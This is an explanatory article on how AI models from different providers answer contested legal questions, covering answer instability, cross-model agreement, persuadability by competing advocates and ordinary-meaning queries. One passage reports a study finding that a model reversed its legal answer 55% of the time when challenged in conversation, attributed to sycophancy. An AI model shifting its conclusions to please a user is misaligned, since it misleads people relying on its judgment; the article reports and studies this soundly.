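# How frontier AI models disagree on contested legal questions

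## What makes a legal question contested and how disagreement is measured

A legal question is contested when competent lawyers or judges answer it differently and no authority has settled it. People, including lawyers and a few judges, now put such questions to large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) mentions an animal-cruelty case in which Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals asked a model whether shutting a dog in a parked car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat would harm it.

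Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available, come from a small number of providers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each provider trains its own models, so two of them may interpret a disputed statute differently. Someone who asks only one model can't tell what another provider's model would have answered. Finding out requires an experiment, which is harder to design than it looks, partly because of the nature of legal questions and partly because the same model can give different answers to the same question.

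### Why the law leaves questions open

Much legal disagreement starts with the wording of a law. Brannon (2023), in *Statutory Interpretation*, a guide for members of the US Congress, opens with an imaginary law that lawyers have argued over for decades, "No vehicles in the park." Most readers would say it bans a minivan. They are less sure about bicycles, strollers and golf carts, or about an ambulance on its way to an injured visitor. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish between ambiguous and vague words. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" may refer to bodily, emotional or reputational harm. A vague word, such as "tall", has one meaning with unclear limits. "Vehicle" is mostly vague, because readers know roughly what it means but disagree about whether it covers a particular thing.

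Legislatures often leave a law's scope unclear on purpose. They use general terms to cover situations they cannot foresee, to leave the details to an agency, or because both sides would vote only for looser wording. At other times they did not think of the case. A judge applying a 1950 park rule on vehicles to a drone has to decide whether the drone is a vehicle, and whether it matters that it can carry a person.

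Some laws are written to require judgment. Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes the answer in advance (a limit of 30 miles an hour), from a standard, which leaves the answer to be judged case by case (drive with reasonable care). Two people can agree on the facts and the wording of a standard and still disagree about whether the driver met it. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025), which gave several models summaries of real appeals, offers an example from free-speech law, where a restriction on commercial speech must be "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. How much is necessary depends on who is judging. The line between rules and standards is not sharp. The park law is written as a rule and works as one for minivans, but applying it to an ambulance takes judgment, as applying a standard does.

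Courts also disagree with one another. The thirteen federal courts of appeals, or "circuits", sit below the US Supreme Court, and each may decide a question of federal law for itself until the Supreme Court rules on it, which may take years or never happen. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), the Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in its 2024 term, while the twelve regional circuits published 3,420 precedential opinions in the 2025 fiscal year. A circuit's first published decision on a question generally binds its later panels, so conflicts between circuits, known as circuit splits, tend to persist. The same survey counts 97 decisions from 2025 that opened or widened a split and still stood in July 2026.

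The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Court Watcher* (2026) reports a recent split among federal appeals courts over what counts as a "controlled substance". Federal sentencing guidelines provide for heavier sentences for certain repeat drug offenders but do not define the term. In July 2026 the First Circuit joined three other circuits in holding that the drug must be on the federal list. Seven circuits also accept a state's list. A defendant whose earlier convictions involved a drug that only the state had banned may therefore avoid the heavier sentence in Boston but receive it in Chicago.

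A split decision is a disagreement within a single court, in which at least one judge on an appeal panel dissents. In the same month, a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit held that a non-citizen in immigration detention may challenge the detention in court before any final order of removal. Split decisions and conflicts between circuits often occur together, but either can occur alone. Two unanimous panels in different circuits can contradict each other, and a panel can divide on a question that no other court has faced.

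### Words and purposes

Statutory interpretation is deciding what an enacted law means for the case at hand, such as whether the park law covers the ambulance. The two dominant theories in the United States are textualism, which reads a law mainly by its words, and purposivism, which reads it mainly by what it was meant to achieve. Suppose the city wants to mount a Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A textualist may well say that the truck is a vehicle and must stay out. A purposivist who thinks the law exists to protect walkers from traffic will allow it, since a truck on a pedestal doesn't endanger them.

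The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Brannon explains that both camps say they are carrying out the legislature's will, and that both use much the same tools, though in a different order and with different weight. Judges of all kinds start with ordinary meaning, which is what the text would convey to an ordinary speaker of the language, but they disagree about what that meaning is. Two textualists could disagree about the memorial, since one might hold that a truck without fuel or a driver is no longer a vehicle. Knowing that a judge or a model leans towards textualism therefore narrows the range of likely answers but doesn't determine which one they will give.

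Judges must decide contested cases. As the Supreme Court held in 1821, "we must decide it, if it be brought before us." A model can instead decline to choose or reply that the law is unsettled, which researchers call abstention. Whether an experiment allows abstention affects what it can find.

### Telling disagreement from noise

Suppose someone asks two models from different providers whether the ambulance may enter the park, and one answers yes and the other no. A single pair of answers cannot show that the providers' models disagree about the law.

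One possible cause of disagreement is instability, meaning that the same model reaches different conclusions when asked the identical question again. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measure stability by asking a question with two possible winners 20 times and taking the share of the more common answer. If a model finds for the first party 14 times and for the second 6 times, its stability on that question is 14/20, or 70%. Stability ranges from 50%, an even split, to 100%, the same answer every time.

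Comparing models by a single answer from each can be badly misleading. If two models both favour the first party 70% of the time, they will give opposite answers with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, although their leanings are identical. If the second model instead favours the second party 70% of the time, the probability rises only to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 58%. The real difference between the models accounts for the 16-point increase, and asking one question once cannot reveal it. Cross-provider divergence, in the strict sense, is the disagreement that remains after allowing for each model's disagreement with itself.

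Wording can also distort comparisons between models. Prompt sensitivity is a change of conclusion when the question stays the same but its phrasing changes, for instance from "Does the law forbid the ambulance?" to "Does the law allow the ambulance?" *Prompting from the bench* (2025), a study of models as guides to ordinary meaning, cites evidence that their judgments about legal texts are highly sensitive to phrasing. Prompt sensitivity differs from instability because a model may answer each wording the same way in all twenty trials and still reach opposite conclusions on the two. Researchers who use only one wording can therefore mistake two models' different reactions to a phrase for different views of the law. To avoid this, they can ask every model many times, in several wordings, and compare the full range of answers.

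Stated confidence is the degree of certainty expressed in a model's answer. Drawing on earlier work by Lin and colleagues, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme distinguish it from stability, which describes how consistent a model's answers are when the same question is repeated. The model that split 14 to 6 might have given 90% confidence with all twenty answers. Another might give the same answer every time and add that the point is close, which is arguably the best a model can do with a contested question. Neither stated confidence nor stability measures how often a model is right, which nobody knows how to measure on these questions.

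### Scoring without an answer key

Testers normally score a model against an answer key, but contested questions have no key that everyone accepts. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) define a hard legal question as one that has no uncontroversial true answer because competent experts are likely to disagree on it. They use split decisions to find such questions, reasoning that appellate judges are competent and try to answer well, so a dissent shows that competent people disagreed. This filter is sensible, but it misses every conflict between unanimous panels.

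Philosophers of law disagree about whether such cases have a right answer. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) describes both positions. Legal realists and their successors held that legal materials often don't determine a single answer, while Ronald Dworkin argued that even a hard case has one, which proper interpretation can in principle discover. The dispute matters less for scoring a model than one might expect, because evaluators have no way to look up the right answer even if Dworkin was correct.

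So researchers use substitutes for a correct answer, most obviously the court's own outcome. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme count a model as accurate when it picks the party that won, but they expect a good model to do only slightly better than 50%. They expect it to exceed 50% at all because the winner's arguments were probably a bit stronger and because the ruling then moved the law in the winner's direction. When a three-judge panel split two to one, a different vote from one judge in the majority would have reversed the "correct" answer.

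Steging and Zbiegień show that the way researchers record split votes can substantially change a model's score. At the European Court of Human Rights, a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases of substance, and a Grand Chamber of seventeen gives the final ruling in a few. Suppose a Chamber finds a violation of the right to a fair trial by four votes to three. One researcher might follow the majority and record a violation. Another might record 0.57 of a violation, the share of judges who voted for one. A third might require unanimity and record no violation, and a fourth might exclude the case as too uncertain. Steging and Zbiegień trained a text classifier, far smaller than a frontier model, under nine such treatments of the Chamber cases. Its average score on 34 Grand Chamber cases ranged from about −6 to 23, depending on the treatment, on a scale where 0 is guesswork and 100 is perfect.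 There were too few cases, and the results varied too much between training runs, to tell which treatment is best.

Survey answers are another substitute. They can't settle a point of appellate procedure, but they are better for some questions, such as what a term ordinarily means. If ordinary meaning is what ordinary speakers understand, surveying those speakers measures it more directly than reading a judge's opinion does. *Prompting from the bench* therefore uses closeness to lay readers' judgments as one test of a model.

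When a study scores models by their agreement with people, disagreement among those people limits the score a model can reach. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compares models with three human annotators who had read a court's opinion together with the dissent. Where the annotators split two to one, no model could agree with more than two of them, however well it reasoned. The models could also answer "Unknown/Hard to Say", and all of them did so more often as the annotators' agreement fell. For most models, the most common mismatch was the model giving this answer when an annotator had picked a side, so this kind of scoring counts caution as disagreement. Every model agreed more with the annotators when it, like them, read the opinion and dissent together.

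Researchers can measure agreement between models without judges or survey panels. This measure shows whether the choice of provider matters, but not whether any provider's model is right. Models may agree because one side has the better argument. They may also agree, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest, because they learned from similar legal texts by similar methods, or because the summary they all read favored one side. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that agreement on a truly open question can be more troubling than disagreement, since it creates the illusion that only one reading exists. They object to treating divergence as a fault to eliminate, though they concede that a model often has to settle on one reading to be useful. Their objection is strongest when the model presents its reading as the only one.

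### What LegalBench leaves out

Ordinary legal benchmarks, the standard tests on which providers' models compete, avoid all this by avoiding contested questions. The best known is LegalBench. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LegalBench*, assembled 162 tasks from 36 sources, with lawyers and legal scholars designing many of them. The tasks cover six skills:

- spotting a legal issue
- recalling a rule
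- applying a rule to facts
- stating the resulting conclusion
- interpreting a text
- recognising what a piece of legal argument is doing

Guha and colleagues chose questions with objectively correct answers for LegalBench, and they warn that the benchmark does not help with tasks on which "reasonable minds may differ". In one task, the model is given the rule that the Uniform Commercial Code governs sales of movable goods and the common law governs services and land, and must decide which applies when Alice sells Bob her bicycle. Nearly three quarters of the tasks are classed as interpretation, but most of these involve work like checking whether a contract clause gives one party the right to inspect the other's books.

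Even so, a little room for dispute remains. One question asks where the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure describe notice requirements. Rules 4 and 5 are both relevant, but the answer key lists Rule 4, on the reading that "notice" means first notice of the lawsuit. A Claude Opus model and Llama 3.1 answered Rule 5 and were marked wrong.

Current scores on *LegalBench* (2026), a public ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, are high and close together. On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30%. OpenAI's best entry, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86.97%. Scores are much lower on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which has models complete legal assignments using documents and spreadsheets. Gemini 4 Argon led that ranking on 19 November with 27.08% of tasks passed, so high *LegalBench* scores do not show that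 models have mastered legal work.

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 4 Argon have nearly equal scores, 88.56% and 88.30%, but they may still give different answers to many questions. Suppose each score is a simple share of correct answers on a test of 10,000 questions, so Claude gets 1,144 wrong and Gemini gets 1,170 wrong. If Gemini misses every question Claude misses, and gives the same wrong answers, they differ on only 26 questions, or 0.26%. If they miss no question in common, they differ on 2,314 questions, or 23.14%. If the questions were yes-or-no and the two models' errors were independent, they would differ on about 20.5%. The published totals are consistent with all three cases. In general, two models with accuracies *a* and *b* disagree on a share of questions between |*a* − *b*| and (1 − *a*) + (1 − *b*).

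Measuring how often models disagree requires results for each question, which few benchmarks report. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports them for 15 models on 305 closed questions. All the models answered 95 questions correctly, and on 205, or 67.2%, some were right and others wrong. That figure overstates how often any two models would differ, because one weak model is enough to make a question count as split. Some splits also reflect gaps in the models' knowledge. Only one model correctly answered one of the hardest questions, about a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling that was too recent for the models' training data. The ruling settles that question, so the split is not evidence that the law is contested.

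## Appeals on which the judges themselves split

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested three models, each from a different provider, on 500 rulings of the federal courts of appeals, each with one dissent.

They left out opinions shorter than 10,000 characters, which tend to be decided on simple procedural points, and those longer than 50,000, which are hard to summarise. They also left out lawsuits that reach federal court only because the parties come from different states, since those cases are governed by state law, which varies. About 13,000 decisions since 1950 would pass the same filters, so others could make the test much larger.

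OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, condensed each ruling into five paragraphs, with three setting out the facts and the other two giving the strongest arguments for each side. Its instructions were to present both sides with equal strength, without hinting at who had won. It also had to change the names of people and organisations, because the models under test had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The questions average 665 words. Each asks the model to think step by step and decide which of two named parties should prevail. A follow-up message then asks for a single answer, with no option to abstain.

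New names are a thin disguise. In the one question that the paper prints in full, the state is still Colorado and the precedents keep their real names. But a model that recognised a case would probably have repeated its outcome, and the models agreed with the courts too rarely for much of that to have happened. (Forecasts of undecided cases avoid the problem altogether.)

### Twenty identical calls

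A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text and then picking one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable piece, so the same question should produce the same answer every time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set the temperature to 0, fixed every other setting they could, and sent each question 20 times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for a total of 10,000 calls per model.

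The answers still varied. In the table, a model counts as unstable on a question if even one of its 20 answers named the other party.

| Model | Unstable questions | Share of 500 | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain why this happens at temperature 0. Computers round when they add long decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider may also send identical calls to different machines, or split the work among processors whose load changes. A tiny numerical difference may change one word, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that word.

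A question counts as unstable if even one of the 20 calls gives a different answer, so the 50.4% does not mean that Gemini's answers were evenly split on half the questions. For both Gemini and GPT-4o, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions fell just short of full stability. A longer test would find more unstable questions, because a model that departs from its usual answer 2% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of giving the same answer in all 20 calls.

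The printed question is an extreme example of instability. Colorado had barred the release of certain criminal records to people who wanted to use them to solicit clients. A law partnership and the director of a recovery programme, who had used the records to write to people facing traffic and alcohol charges, argued that the ban violated their right to free speech. Over 20 calls each, GPT-4o gave its more common answer 12 times and Claude 3.5 gave its 11 times, while Gemini 1.5 split evenly. The models found the restriction no broader than necessary when they upheld the law, and broader than necessary when they struck it down.

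A legal expert read pairs of contradictory answers that one model had given to the same question and found the analysis sound in all of them. The two answers in each pair gave different weight to the same arguments or interests. A lawyer who received only one answer could not have told from its quality that the model might reach the opposite conclusion if asked again.

The three models mostly wavered on different questions, which suggests that instability reflects more than how close a case was. All three were unstable on the same 24 questions, about twice the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated, but the correlations between their stability scores were only 0.12 to 0.18, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. One model's wavering is therefore weak evidence that the law itself is close. Ten of the 24 questions were criminal matters, roughly the share expected from the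 federal appeals docket, and the rest ranged from bankruptcy to tribal jurisdiction.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions and found it unstable on 14, or 28%. OpenAI fixed o1's temperature at 1, which should have made its answers less stable than GPT-4o's, but they were more stable. If the two models were equally unstable, a gap that large would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report this as a 96% likelihood that o1 is more stable, which isn't quite what such a test shows, though the result does suggest that o1 is more stable.

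### When instability looks like divergence

Instability limits how often two models can agree, and a short formula gives the limit. Let *p* be the share of runs in which one model favours party 1, and *q* the same share for another model. If the runs are independent, both name party 1 with probability *pq* and both name party 2 with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). So

agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

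When *p* and *q* are both 0.7, the expected rate of agreement is 0.49 + 0.09, or 58%, even though the two models have exactly the same leaning. A single model asked twice would agree with itself at the same rate.

The formula is equivalent to ½ + 2(*p* − ½)(*q* − ½), so agreement is 50% if either model is evenly split, whatever the other one does. If one model always gives the same answer, agreement can't exceed the stability of the other.

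The published agreement rates among the three models therefore reflect both real differences and noise. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave the same answer 79.3% of the time, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 did so 71.7% of the time, and Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 did so 70.0% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's margins of error for these rates are consistent with 10,000 comparisons of single answers for each pair.

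A rough calculation can separate the two parts. If each model's stability on its unstable questions were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the model would depart from its usual answer in a quarter of its runs on those questions. That is 2.7% of all runs for Claude 3.5, 10.8% for GPT-4o and 12.6% for Gemini 1.5. If two models had the same usual answer to every question, their rate of disagreement could not exceed the sum of their figures.

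| Pair | Observed disagreement | Most that instability would explain | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 20.8% | 13.4% | about 7 points |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.3% | 23.4% | about 5 points |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 30.0% | 15.3% | about 15 points |

The remainder is cross-provider divergence in the strict sense. It is probably larger than the table shows, because GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had more near-stable questions than they would under an even spread. Still, instability could account for much of the apparent disagreement between providers, and possibly most of it for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5.

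Comparing each model's majority answer over the 20 runs would remove most of the noise. A model with a 70% chance of favouring one party in a single run has about a 95% chance of favouring that party in at least 11 of 20 runs. The researchers have released their questions and code, so anyone willing to pay for the model calls could make this comparison.

### Closer to each other than to the court

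The models agreed with one another 70% to 79% of the time, but with the court only 46% to 54% of the time. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 had matched the court at their observed rates but otherwise answered independently, then by the agreement formula they would have agreed with each other about 50% of the time. They agreed 79% of the time, so something other than the courts' answers was making their answers similar.

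Claude 3.5's rate of matching the court can't be distinguished from chance, and the results for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are borderline. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme report all three results as statistically significant, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 slightly better than chance and Gemini 1.5 worse. But their margins of error, about one percentage point, treat the 10,000 calls to each model as independent, even though the 20 calls about each case mostly repeat each other. Counting the 500 cases instead gives a margin closer to four points. The gap between 50% and 79% is too wide for this correction to matter.

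One explanation they offer is the summaries. The judges had full briefs and the whole record of the case, while the models had five paragraphs written by o1. If o1 made one side sound a little better, against its instructions, all three models would have leaned towards that side. This could easily go unnoticed, since choosing which facts to include already favours one side. The test would then have partly measured o1's reading of each case.

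Their other explanation for the agreement is that the models had similar training. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because every model read the same summary of each case. Having several models or lawyers summarise each case would help. If the models agreed less when they read different summaries of the same case, then sharing a summary had caused much of their agreement.

Research outside the law makes the training explanation more plausible. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two chatbot responses was better, on a benchmark with an answer key. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different providers, were right 91% to 93% of the time. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent.

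In that test, Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of six frontier models were about as correlated across providers (0.42) as among three Gemini models (0.40). Adjusting for item difficulty, as measured by weaker models' results, left the correlation almost unchanged, so difficulty does not seem to explain it. The researchers could not identify the cause. No intermediary had rewritten the material, so frontier models can evidently lean the same way without one. When someone seeks a second opinion from another provider's model, agreement is therefore weaker support than it seems.

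### Fifteen appeals with competing advocates

In court, one side often has the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis tested how much this affects the outcome when a model decides the case. A judge should be open to persuasion, since otherwise a hearing is pointless, but the result shouldn't depend on who could afford the more eloquent lawyer.

The study used 15 split decisions: five chosen at random from the American set described above, five recent rulings of the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five recent rulings of the Irish Supreme Court. GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as advocates. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, 1,200 arguments in all. For half of these, the advocate received only the facts and the legal issue. For the other half, it also received a summary of the real lawyers' arguments.

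Twenty set-ups then acted as judges, many of them differing only in how much reasoning the model was allowed. In each of about 24,000 trials, the judge received the facts, the issue and one argument for each side, written by two different advocates.

Because each advocate appeared at random on either side, a judge that ignored the quality of argument should have let each of them win about half the time. Persuadability measures the departure from half. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* meetings before a judge, then

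pairwise persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 meetings and the other wins 25, the score is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. The score ranges from 0, when both win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. Population persuadability is the same measure averaged over all six pairs of advocates. Adding either score to 50% gives the win rate of whichever advocate the judge favoured.

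A judge that tossed a coin every time would still score around 0.04 with about 100 trials per pair, because the formula ignores which advocate is ahead and chance imbalances therefore add up instead of cancelling. Suttle and Lillis report population scores from 0.08 to 0.20, all statistically significant. The table shows seven of the 20 set-ups, with the scores converted to win rates for the trials in which the advocates had seen only the facts and issue.

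| Judge model | Favoured advocate's win rate, all pairs | Win rate in the most lopsided pair | Result changed when order was reversed | Usual answer given when no one argued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 60.3% | 73.3% | 18.1% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, longer thinking* | 61.0% | 67.2% | 11.2% | 92% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 60.8% | 72.4% | 17.2% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-chat 3.1 | 68.5% | 89.7% | 16.4% | 92% |
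| Claude Haiku 4.5, thinking | 67.0% | 81.9% | 21.6% | 89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, reasoning | 70.1% | 85.2% | 27.2% | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 58.9% | 63.1% | 57.8% | 72% |

*The last two figures in this row are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, because Google had withdrawn the earlier version.

The large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were almost equally persuadable on average, with the better advocate winning about 61% of the time before each. Persuadability varied much more among small models and open-weight models. When the advocates were badly mismatched, the stronger one won nearly 90% of the time before DeepSeek-chat.

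GPT-5-nano has the lowest average in the table. A judge can score low because it has formed its own view of the case, or because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. To distinguish the two, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide on the facts alone, then asked it again with a single argument for the side it had rejected. GPT-5-nano changed its answer 82% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17% for GPT-5.1. Unlike GPT-5-nano, the large models apparently held views of their own.

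Providers' models differed when the same argument came as a reply in a conversation, with the model's earlier answer still visible. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then changed its answer 55% of the time, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11% for GPT-5.1. The rate rose in all four Claude set-ups, by 31 to 59 percentage points. Suttle and Lillis attribute this rise to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. A lawyer who objects to a model's first answer may get quite different responses depending on the provider.

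The judges also differed in what persuaded them. Across the 20 set-ups taken together, submissions that opened with a precedent won more often than those that opened with the words of the law, but they won less often before both versions of Gemini 3 Pro and before GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro also tended to favour the advocate who made fewer points, while the Qwen models favoured the one who made more. These are correlations, and a strong precedent is not available in every case. The labels for the arguments are also unreliable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned them and matched the human labels for opening arguments only 70% of the time.

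It is hard to say whether legal substance or style persuaded the judges. In all eight match-ups between two versions of the same advocate, the version that had seen the real lawyers' arguments won more often than the one that had not, usually by a small margin. Persuadability also tended to be higher in American cases than in Irish ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 0.20 against 0.07. Suttle and Lillis take this as a hint that judges respond to legal content when they can follow it, although the models' greater knowledge of American law might have been expected to make them harder to persuade in American cases. With only five cases per country, a couple of unusual ones could produce the same result.

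### The order of the arguments

For each judge, Suttle and Lillis reran the 116 trials that had matched GPT-4o against GPT-5.1, with the parties and their arguments in reverse order, which should make no legal difference. The result changed in 11% of trials when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge and in 58% when GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning was.

Seven set-ups consistently favoured either the party presented first or the one presented second. Both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, favoured the second. The paper's text also lists Gemini with longer thinking as biased, but its table shows that model choosing the first party 51.3% of the time, which is close to even. None of the large models from the three main providers showed a significant bias in the table.

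Suttle and Lillis argue that reversing the order did more than expose ordinary instability. They compare the share of changed results with how often each model left its usual answer when it heard no arguments. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that is 18.1% against 3%. The agreement formula suggests a fairer comparison. Two runs of a model whose stability is *s* will differ with probability 2*s*(1 − *s*), and when stability varies between cases, the average can't exceed the value at the average *s*. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the ceiling is 5.8%, so its 18.1% does look like an effect of order. For Gemini 3.1 Pro the ceiling is 14.7%, above the 11.2% observed, and instability alone could explain everything. GPT-5.1 falls in between, at 17.2% against 13.0%, too small a gap to settle with 116 trials. (All this assumes that the models were as steady with arguments as without them.)

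### What law graduates made of the same arguments

Two law graduates read 180 pairs of the advocates' arguments. Both arguments in a pair were for the same side of the same case, and each graduate chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed on 100 pairs, or 56%, compared with about half if they had chosen at random. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was 0.12.

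Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate, as the model judges did, though only one graduate's preference was statistically significant. The rankings differed below first place. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, while one graduate ranked Gemini 3 Pro last and the other Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suttle and Lillis conclude that the model judges were responding to at least some features of the arguments that the graduates did not think important.

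That seems right, but two graduates who barely agree with each other are a poor standard to measure the models against. They also rated arguments without deciding any cases, so the comparison can't show whether a human judge would have been easier or harder to persuade than the models. Suttle and Lillis acknowledge that the people to test are senior lawyers and judges, who are expensive to recruit.

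The experiment also doesn't show how often two providers' models would pick the same winner, because the published results describe each model separately. In the facts-and-issue trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with longer thinking had a significant preference in 13 of the 15 cases and sided with the party that won in court in 6 of those 13. Gemini 3 Pro with longer thinking sided with the winner in 6 of 12 such cases, and GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning did so in 5 of 11. These samples are tiny, but the rates look similar to those of the older models, which agreed with the courts about as often as a coin toss would.

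### Whether newer models are steadier

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 are several generations out of date, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the 500 questions on their successors. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a November paper on AI models as judges, still cites the old figure of instability on up to half the questions.

The nearest substitute is the last column of the table of judges, which gives how often newer models gave their usual answer when no one argued. The large ones did so 92% to 97% of the time. Under the even-spread assumption used earlier, the older models would have averaged about 97% (Claude 3.5), 89% (GPT-4o) and 87% (Gemini 1.5), though the last two probably did somewhat better. So any improvement looks modest. However, only a third of the cases come from the same set, and the older models had also read both sides' arguments.

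*Same Question, Different Answers* (National Law Review, 2025) summarises a test with many more runs, written up by the researcher who ran it. The test comprised 12,000 runs of four models from 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4). Each model repeated each task 1,000 times, with settings chosen to make the output as consistent as possible. Two answers counted as consistent if both their outcomes and their reasoning had the same meaning, even if the wording differed. For example, the outcomes "No" and "Unenforceable" would match.

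| Type of task | Consistency, complex version | Consistency, simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying law to new facts | 17–61% | 62–92% |
| Finding and citing authorities | below 26% | 21–75% |

The ranges cover the four models. The models were nearly perfectly consistent on questions that resembled a bar exam, but much less consistent on those where a lawyer would want help. The researcher adds that human inconsistency tends to follow patterns with identifiable causes, such as fatigue, whereas no one could find a trigger for the models' variation.

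These percentages are not comparable with the stability scores for the split appeals, because two answers that favour the same party for different reasons would count as stable there but inconsistent here. The complex tasks also contained more and longer sub-questions, and if the whole set has to match, small variations compound. Five independent sub-questions that each match 90% of the time will all match only 59% of the time.

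The test was also narrow, despite its 12,000 runs. At 1,000 runs per task, each of the four models did only three tasks, even if each task touched several areas of law. Repeated runs measure a model's consistency on those tasks precisely but reveal little about other legal questions. National Law Review's summary doesn't list the tasks, so readers can't judge whether any were contested in the way a split appeal is. The test did not include Google's models, and the summary gives no rate of agreement between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's.

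Tests from 2026 suggest that current models are fairly consistent when a question has a right answer. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) had models label legal documents. A Claude Sonnet model gave the same label in all 12 responses on 25 of 30 items, and a model called Astra did so on 28. But Astra was consistently wrong on six items, while Sonnet was consistently wrong on one.

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta found similar steadiness outside the law. They had nine models judge material such as toxic or unsafe text, and chose items likely to leave a judge uncertain. They then repeated the question, added a meaningless string of characters to the instructions, or swapped the order of two arguments. On average, this changed 2% of verdicts for Claude 4.6 Opus and 9% for Grok 4.1 Reasoning, with the other seven models in between.

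How consistently a model judges the same question seems to depend heavily on how close the choice is. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), researchers had a model compare answers from two other models of almost equal quality, then repeated the comparison with nothing changed. The verdict changed on 21.2% of the prompts. The verdicts that never changed were those where one answer was plainly better, and the researchers expect less instability when the two models differ more in quality. They tested only one pair of models on general prompts, but an appeal that divided its judges is much more like the close comparisons than the easy ones.

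## The ordinary meaning of words in insurance policies

An insurance dispute may depend on the meaning of a single word. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit decided in 2024, the word was "landscaping". A contractor had installed an in-ground trampoline in a customer's backyard, the customer sued him for doing it negligently, and his insurer refused to defend him. His policy covered landscaping but didn't define the term.

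The court decided the case without deciding what "landscaping" means, because the contractor had said on his insurance application that he did no work on recreational or playground equipment, and under Alabama law the application is part of the contract. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed, but wrote a separate opinion about the word's ordinary meaning. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) recounts that Newsom started with dictionaries. One definition required natural features, which would leave out walkways and accent lights, and another required an aesthetic purpose, which would leave out regrading a yard. He then asked ChatGPT "as a lark".

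ChatGPT defined landscaping as altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and its examples included paths, fences and water features. This definition was closer to Newsom's own understanding of the word than the dictionary definitions were, and he wrote that he no longer found the idea of learning everyday meanings from a model ridiculous. An in-ground trampoline arguably counts as landscaping under this definition, though the insurer's lawyer could reply that play is neither an aesthetic nor a practical purpose.

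Newsom returned to the idea later that year in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber held a shop cashier at gunpoint, and federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence when a robber "physically restrained" someone. The guidelines give tying, binding and locking up as examples. The robber did not tie up the cashier, but the court held that the phrase applied because the cashier had no practical choice but to stay and comply.

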